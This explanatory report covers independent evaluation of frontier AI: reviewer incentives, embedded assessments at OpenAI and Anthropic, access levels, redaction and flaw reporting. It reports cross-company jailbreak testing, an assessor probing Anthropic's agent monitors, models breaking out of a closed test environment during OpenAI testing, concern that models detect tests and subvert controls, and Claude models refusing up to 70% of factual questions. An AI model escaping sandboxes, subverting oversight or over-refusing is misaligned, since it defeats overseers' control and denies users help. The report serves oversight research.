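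The Gujarat experiment shows how to get people to report what they find. But its auditors already knew which pollutants to measure, so it gives no evidence that independent reviewers are better at discovering hazards nobody has thought of.

### Comparing the reviewers

The answers to the four questions differ between types of reviewer. These are typical arrangements, and there are exceptions to all of them.

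| Reviewer | Who selects it | Who pays | Who can end the work | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | The developer | The developer | The developer | Repeat business from mild findings |
| Unpaid non-profits | Usually the developer | Donors and governments | The developer, by withdrawing access | Continued access from mild findings, attention and donations from alarming ones |
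| Government institutes | The government, usually with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Either side | Political approval, which may favour harsh or mild findings |
| Rival developers | Each other | Each company pays its own costs | Either company | Customers from harsh findings, lenient treatment in return for mild ones |
| Academics | Themselves, if they use the public product | Universities and funders, sometimes including developers | Nobody, unless they need special access | Publications from striking findings, future jobs or grants from mild ones |

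Calling a reviewer "unpaid" can be misleading. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but the companies give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. The types of reviewer also overlap, since METR receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office.

Every type of reviewer has incentives, but those incentives differ, which is useful. A finding deserves more weight when it goes against the reviewer's own interest, as when a contractor reports a serious flaw or a rival finds that a model is fairly safe.

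### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models.

OpenAI reported strengths as well as weaknesses in the Claude models, though a competitor might have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did less well on tests of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. OpenAI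 also chose to report that in one jailbreaking scenario the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. For one test, red teamers had developed effective sequences of messages against particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to the others. This is likely to make a model that the red teamers never attacked look better than it is, because it may have weaknesses they had no reason to look for.

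The exchange avoided situations where a rival's incentives would matter most. Both companies tested models that were already public, so neither could delay the other's launch. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said had improved in several of the areas tested. Each company also knew that the other would publish findings about it, which may have discouraged harsh but fair criticism as well as unfair criticism.

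It isn't clear how much either company learned. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. Some of Anthropic's tests covered less familiar topics, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI valued them mainly as further confirmation that its models behaved well. A rival has the skill to run demanding tests and doesn't need the other company's money, but its staff may have much the same idea of what could go wrong.

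In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some people think this is unlikely because the competition is so fierce. A rival that tested an unreleased model would also learn what was coming, so developers will probably be more willing to exchange tests of models they have already released.

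### The terms of METR's risk report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows how a reviewer can depend on developers even without taking their money. The four participating developers gave METR non-public information and access to their internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself.

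The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

However, METR also let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the weakest safeguards withdrew, the published report would cover four companies with fairly good practices, and readers couldn't tell that two others had taken part.

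METR said that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the exercise's design and some of its judgements. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies removed information. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

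METR mentions these omissions while describing how its relationships with the companies influenced its work. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is normally good practice, but a flattering claim with equally poor support would probably have met less resistance. METR stood by its conclusions and said that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Few reviewers describe their own compromises so openly. METR's account suggests that a developer can influence a reviewer by controlling access, much as it can by controlling payment.

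### Shared funders and a shared outlook

Reviewers who are independent of every developer can still be too similar to one another. In September 2026, Curi reported for Axios that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritize preventing catastrophes caused by AI.

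One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reported questions about the field's independence.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. He argued that most of them belong to a network that grew with effective altruist funding, and that the same people appear in several of them. A METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of the funds that support METR.

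METR replied that it takes no funding from leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees. Its named supporters include Pew, the Packard Foundation, the British government's institute, and funders associated with effective altruism. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

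The point about Christiano answers the concern about that investigation, but leaves open who at METR should work on later assessments of OpenAI. The other replies mostly address whether developers can buy favourable findings. They don't answer the concern about outlook, because a group can refuse all company money and still worry about the same hazards as everyone else in its field. If nearly every evaluator specialises in weapons and loss of control, they may all neglect discrimination or emotional dependence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

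The critics' evidence is also limited. Shared funders and colleagues are a reason to suspect that these groups have the same blind spots, but nobody has shown which hazards they missed as a result. The two accusations also imply different errors. Close ties to companies should make evaluators too lenient, while a preoccupation with catastrophe could make them too alarmist about some risks. The same group could make both errors on different subjects. Some critics, including White House officials and AI executives, have their own interest in who replaces the existing evaluators.

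In its letter, the forum accepts that variety matters and asks developers to hire several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. This would help only if developers looked beyond the forum's usual circle. Consulting firms, consumer groups and disability organisations, for example, would bring different priorities, though many would need help with the technical work.

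### Ways to reduce dependence

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, because readers can allow for a conflict if they know about it. METR's account of its pilot is a good example. But readers who learn that METR left out some unflattering claims still can't tell how much those claims would have changed their view, and disclosure does not reduce METR's need for access.

The details of disclosure rules matter too. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't address the influence of future access. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a generous job offer from the company he is assessing and fears it won't invite him back if his report is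 critical.

Cooling-off periods would deal with some of this by making people wait before they move between a developer and a reviewer, but they also exclude people with useful knowledge. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Much of that expertise comes from working for a developer. A ban on discussing jobs with a company during a review, and for a year or so afterwards, would do less harm than a ban on former employees because it wouldn't exclude anyone for past experience, though it might still discourage some people from becoming reviewers.

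Cooling-off periods can't prevent friendships from forming during the work. Chiodo worries that embedded assessors will join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the assessors would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggested that auditors in complex fields might need assignments longer than a year.

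With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would use it to pay the reviewers. In 2008, New York's attorney general negotiated a more modest reform with the credit rating agencies that required payment before an agency delivered its rating. Both reforms make it harder to withhold payment after a bad result. Duflo and colleagues thought central payment would achieve little if plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. METR's experience supports this, because the organization made concessions to maintain its relationships even though it already has independent funding.

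Random assignment deals with that problem more directly, but it needs enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same work, whereas only a handful of groups can assess a leading model for a particular risk. A developer would also have to accept whichever group it was assigned, and it has little reason to do so voluntarily.

Random selection doesn't guarantee variety either. If eight of ten qualified groups share the same outlook, two groups drawn at random will both come from those eight about 62% of the time. It would be better to divide the groups by expertise and outlook first, then draw one from each category.

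The last proposal is a body that inspects the reviewers. The United States created one for financial auditors in 2002, after accounting scandals. It decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that idea. An equivalent body for AI could examine claims a reviewer left out and ask why a company withdrew from an assessment. It would have to recruit from the same small field as the reviewers, so it would need its own rules on conflicts of interest and some staff from outside that field.

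Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors even before the experiment began, but auditors still filed false reports because hardly anyone checked their readings. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the staff and access to repeat some of the reviewers' tests, as well as the power to punish dishonest reviewers.

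## What outside reviewers may see and publish

Even a reviewer with no reason to please a developer can judge only what the developer lets it see, and the public usually learns only what the developer lets the reviewer publish. In 2026, some developers began letting outsiders work inside their offices. These outsiders got much more access than most earlier evaluators, but their contracts let the developers remove evidence from the published reports.

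### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. An evaluator can have plenty of one and very little of another. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

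Evaluators can have three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further.

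Embedded assessors may also see how the company trains, monitors and uses its models. Each kind of access supports different claims.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | This prompt gets a harmful answer | The model has no dangerous abilities behind its safeguards |
| An unreleased model's inputs and outputs | The model can do this task when its safeguards are off | The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
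| Word probabilities and some internal activity | This rare answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing | Further training wouldn't make the model more dangerous |
| Full internals and further training | An attacker who retrained the model could achieve at least this much | The company uses the model safely |
| Training records and earlier versions | Training rewarded this bad habit | The company's monitoring would catch the habit |
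| Internal systems and logs | The monitoring misses this kind of misbehaviour | Nothing went wrong where nobody was recording |
| Staff interviews and messages | Staff don't follow the written procedure | What the staff believe about the model is true |

Evaluators who test only the public product face safeguards and usage limits, which may prevent them from collecting enough results. When they test an unreleased model, its written reasoning can help them tell whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused to try.

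Grey-box access can let evaluators make some measurements with far fewer tries. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read its replies would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word in the answer can multiply those probabilities to calculate the chance of that answer directly. But this works only for an answer the evaluator has already written out, and the model could give the same dangerous information in many other words.

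More access can also show that an alarming test result about a model was wrong. Evaluators with enough time can repeat the test and may find that it was flawed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. AL1, which combines black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, would suit a model that is much more capable than the last one. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, would suit cases such as when the decision to release a model depends on the results. But somebody has to judge how much more capable a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may examine it, even though the outside review is partly meant to determine that.

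In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. They run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. Three days of white-box access might provide little assurance, because the auditors would barely have time to use it. Even an audit with unlimited time wouldn't reach the top level if the auditors had to trust the company's word that the model they examined was the one in use. The embedded projects of 2026 are all well short of that level, because they are limited in scope and the developer decides which records to hand over.

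### Why testing the finished model can come too late

Apollo Research argues that some of the worst harm could happen while a company is still using a model internally, often long before release. A model that worked against its developer might start running unsupervised on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether monitoring covers every place the model runs or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo also shares Chan's concern that models can detect when someone is testing them.

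The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because the models broke out of a closed test environment during OpenAI's internal testing. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it offers the kind of work it recommends, but the timing of the attack is hard to dispute.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For its project at OpenAI, it chose four:

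- Training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developer's controls.
- Demanding tests and red teaming don't provoke such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model planned it, its reasoning would give it away.

A specific claim is harder for a developer to reinterpret after a bad result. But evaluators who only check claims may miss hazards that no claim covers, the usual weakness of an audit against a fixed standard. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators to investigate more broadly so they can also find "unknown unknowns".

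Tests of the finished product are still necessary. Emotional dependence develops among users after release, and a reviewer reading training records in the developer's office would have trouble noticing it.

### The embedded projects of 2026

In the earliest project, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The work required access to systems that no customer can reach.

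Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

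Longer projects followed. Their terms differ considerably, and some remain unclear.

| Project | Duration | Scope | Staff contact | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | About 15 interviews | None, but free tokens | Public report; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
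| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months from November | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitoring | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear |
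| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Public report; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging training by studying what happens inside models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Goodfire will publish findings as it goes; redaction terms unclear |

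Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. A reasonable argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or may be describing a plan the company later dropped. Apollo can still use what employees say to decide where to look. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

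Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Refusing such an offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it could still lose a future offer by publishing a harsh report.

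### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI is speeding up the company's work on its next models. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. If the speed-up is large, a developer may improve its models faster than anyone can test them.

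According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.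 Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day.

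METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because evidence of how AI speeds up research may well show competitors how to do the same. The redactions also didn't hide the main bad news. The report raised public concern about how close developers are to having AI build its own successors, and NPR says it led some people to call for new regulation.

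The missing evidence still matters, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. The redactions therefore make METR's judgement hard to check, even if readers can fairly easily believe that it was honest.

A narrower right to redact would help. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer be allowed to redact only information that meets a precise definition of sensitive, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Apollo's agreement partly does this by ruling out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But many unfavourable findings are also confidential, so the developer can always give confidentiality as the reason for redacting them.

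Someone else could check the redactions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then act on evidence that the public can't see, but the public still won't know whether that evidence is convincing. A second outside group could read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short opinion on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

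### The promise of "employee-like" access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI announced the four projects as part of its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

Giving outside reviewers the same access as employees is a vague standard, because no employee sees everything and a recruiter sees much less than a senior researcher. Charnock and colleagues define it more usefully as the access of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They propose that evaluators also get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

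Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so it couldn't tell the public about a serious flaw it found only in one of them.

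Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She thought not being able to talk to them was a serious loss, because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors could read OpenAI employees' Slack messages, which would be particularly useful for learning about worries that never reached a formal document.

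Employees who are allowed to talk to assessors might also be cautious. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier in the dispute over confidential information, citing a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A list of approved employees could reassure some of them by making clear who may speak, but it also lets the company choose whom the assessors can most easily hear from.

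OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September.

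In early December, Apollo complained that it was getting less access than the announced terms provided. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said discussions were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a Nightingale memo that described the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

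The two sides' statements don't establish what OpenAI had agreed to provide or when. If Meinke's description is right and the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could comment on the first of its four claims, but only for one part of one model's training. It would have little basis for judging the other three, which concern tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would notice.

### The developers' case for limits

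Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Even the word probabilities that come with grey-box access can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. A reviewer working in a developer's office may overhear plans that have nothing to do with the assessment. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and METR has now worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

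Some access creates security risks as well. An evaluator who can study a model's safeguards learns how to get past them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Assessors who read records of how people use a model might see private conversations that users never agreed to share with an outside group.

A more ordinary problem is that outside assessment takes staff time. Someone has to negotiate the contract, set up secure accounts and answer the assessors' questions, and this work often falls to people who would otherwise be fixing safety problems. Companies may also fear that assessors will find something that damages their reputation or leads to a lawsuit. That fear is understandable, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because outside assessment is partly meant to find such things.

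Bringing evaluators into the office partly solves the security problem. Sensitive material can stay on the company's machines, and the company can supervise visitors, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take home. This is presumably one reason OpenAI is supplying Transluce with devices. But a developer that supplies the devices could also watch what the evaluators are looking for.

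Other measures are familiar from computer security and older kinds of inspection:

- Temporary accounts that switch themselves off, and that open only the files an evaluator needs.
- Logs of which files each evaluator opened.
- Rooms where evaluators can read documents but not copy them.
- An interface that lets evaluators run certain tests on the inside of a model without getting a copy of it.
- Confidentiality agreements, background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a competitor.

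Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, so companies with valuable secrets can evidently tolerate outside inspection. In many of those industries, though, the law requires companies to admit inspectors, whereas AI developers can still refuse them.

Newer technical tools could let an evaluator check a fact without seeing the information behind it. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that could run an evaluator's test on a company's data and release only the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a document wasn't in its training data while keeping the data secret. Charnock and colleagues write in their access taxonomy that these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them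 at large scale. The tools are also better suited to precise questions than to open-ended searching, because an evaluator has to know what to ask.

User privacy may be easier to protect. In the study of emotional use of ChatGPT, classifiers searched millions of conversations without anyone reading them. Assessors could work similarly, reading individual conversations only when the users have agreed or the company has removed identifying details.

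Standard contracts and a single employee to handle the assessors' requests would reduce the staff time that access requires, but would not eliminate it.

### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor itself was.

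| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside the model, especially its early layers |
| Detect whether a model is lying | Four language models | Seeing one hidden layer; going deeper added little |

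The differences make sense because more queries help much more in detecting unequal treatment than in exposing a developer that fakes the answers. Unequal treatment shows up in averages, which anyone can estimate more precisely by asking more questions. Four times as many queries generally halve the random error. A developer that fakes answers can fake the extra ones too, so the auditor needs to see whether the model's internal activity matches the question.

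For some purposes, a developer that won't show outsiders the inside of its model can offer them more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues call these resources fungible, meaning that one can replace another without making the audit worse. They suggest that companies and auditors could bargain over all three, although most of the argument so far has been about access to the model.

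The experiment can't set a minimum for a real audit. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and a better auditing method might have done more with the same resources. The auditing networks also learned from examples with known answers, which someone looking for a new hazard doesn't have. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies the detectors hadn't been trained on, more computing power still helped, but deeper access didn't always help.

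They also cite an earlier exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model didn't. This exercise is closer to what embedded assessors do, and the extra access seems to have been decisive in it.

None of this research measures the value of access to interviews, messages or internal logs, which critics say is missing at OpenAI. It does suggest that a developer needn't choose between a few trusted insiders and a large group with almost no access. A developer can host only a few groups in its offices, but it could give many more people higher query limits and free computing time without revealing much about how it builds its models. Those people might include clinicians, linguists and disability organisations, which are seldom represented on embedded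 teams.

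## Whether a finding leads to a correction

Letting more people search for hazards helps only if somebody acts on what they find. A pharmacist who notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose has to reach someone at the developer who can repeat the result, accept that it is a problem and change the system. People who relied on the old answers and companies with similar models may then need to hear about it. Losses compound across these steps. If 80% of findings got through each of four steps (report, reproduction, repair and public notice), about 41% would get through all four.

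### Where findings stall

Many findings never reach the developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that researchers are often unsure what to report, when and to whom. A company's terms of use may also forbid methods they need, such as collecting a model's answers automatically. As a result, many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Many companies offer only an email address for reports, which makes it hard for a researcher to stay anonymous and still answer questions.

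A developer that receives a report then has to reproduce the flaw. This is harder with a language model than with most software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. An engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the harmful answer, and would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An engineer with a hundred other reports to check could easily close this one after ten tries.

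A developer that can see the problem may still not repair it. It may trust good measurements over a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or the repair may cost more than the developer's share of the harm. Some repairs are also too narrow. If a developer blocks the wording in the report and then tests the repair with that same wording, the test will pass even if a paraphrase still works. It would be better to test with new prompts from someone who hasn't seen the repair.

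Publishing a flaw in a company's model before the company fixes it helps attackers. Publishing it afterward can still expose other companies, whose models often have the same flaw. But keeping the flaw secret leaves those companies unaware of it and lets the first company delay fixing it indefinitely.

### Borrowing from computer security

Software companies have faced similar problems for decades. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting their solutions to AI. Its 34 authors came from universities, AI companies, bug bounty platforms and elsewhere.

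They began with a standard flaw report, which would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags to help the developer decide what to repair first. For flaws in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel recommend adding how often the bad answer appears. From that number, the engineer in the example above would know that ten tries were too few.

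Developers would also run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, but with a wider scope. Companies that include AI in their bounties often pay only for security flaws, which leaves out problems such as bad mental health advice. Each company would publish rules for testers and offer them a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a tester had broken the rules. Testers could report anonymously and stay in contact with the company while it reproduced and fixed the flaw.

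Finally, a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including other developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and help settle requests for more time. This would take part of the decision away from the developer, because someone else would know when the report had arrived.

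These proposals suit vulnerabilities better than hazards that develop slowly. An engineer can rerun a jailbreak, but no single prompt reproduces emotional dependence, and a user who reported it would be describing months of conversation. A coordination centre would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want. It would need staff to separate serious reports from worthless ones, which anyone can now produce in bulk with a language model. Longpre and colleagues make a good case that the existing arrangements lose findings, but their paper doesn't measure how many more flaws developers would repair under their proposal.

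In 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. Meta refused to sign. Evaluators lose this legal protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or open users' private data. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, but that policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The relevant chapter deals with large-scale risks, so it may not help someone who reports that a chatbot repeats insults in Yoruba.

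Bounties have remained fairly narrow. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and between April and September 2026 it ran bounties on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In February it had set a goal of finding at least as many serious jailbreaks of this kind as all of its hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated red teaming system, compared the system's findings with those from the bounties, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

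An internal system avoids several of the obstacles that stall outsiders' findings. Terms of use don't deter its testing, and its results go straight to the staff who can repair the classifier. But Anthropic itself judged the comparison, which covered one kind of flaw that the company already knew it wanted to find. Outsiders can also publish a flaw that the developer neglects, whereas an automated system's findings go only to the company that runs it. A developer that replaced its bounties with such a system might find more jailbreaks but feel less pressure to repair them.

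### What happened when researchers named companies

Some of the best before-and-after evidence on public findings comes from 2018. It concerns programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which are much narrower than general-purpose models, and companies replaced the versions studied long ago.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results, and within seven months all three had released new versions.

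Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported it in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. These are the error rates for women with darker skin:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
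| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies reduced their error rates by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit too, since it was public and described a problem that seemed to affect the whole industry. Yet in August 2018 their products still made many mistakes on women with darker skin and none on men with lighter skin. This suggests that companies respond more to findings about themselves than to those about their competitors.

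The comparison has limits, though. The first audit didn't include Amazon's and Kairos's products, so they may have improved as well. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and Microsoft or IBM may have been planning a new version anyway. Because the second audit used the same photographs as the first, it can't show how much the products had improved on other faces. Being named also didn't guarantee a thorough fix, since IBM's product still misclassified about one in six women with darker skin.

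Amazon replied that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product, and that results for guessing gender were weak evidence about its separate service for identifying people. Chatbot developers have since made similar objections.

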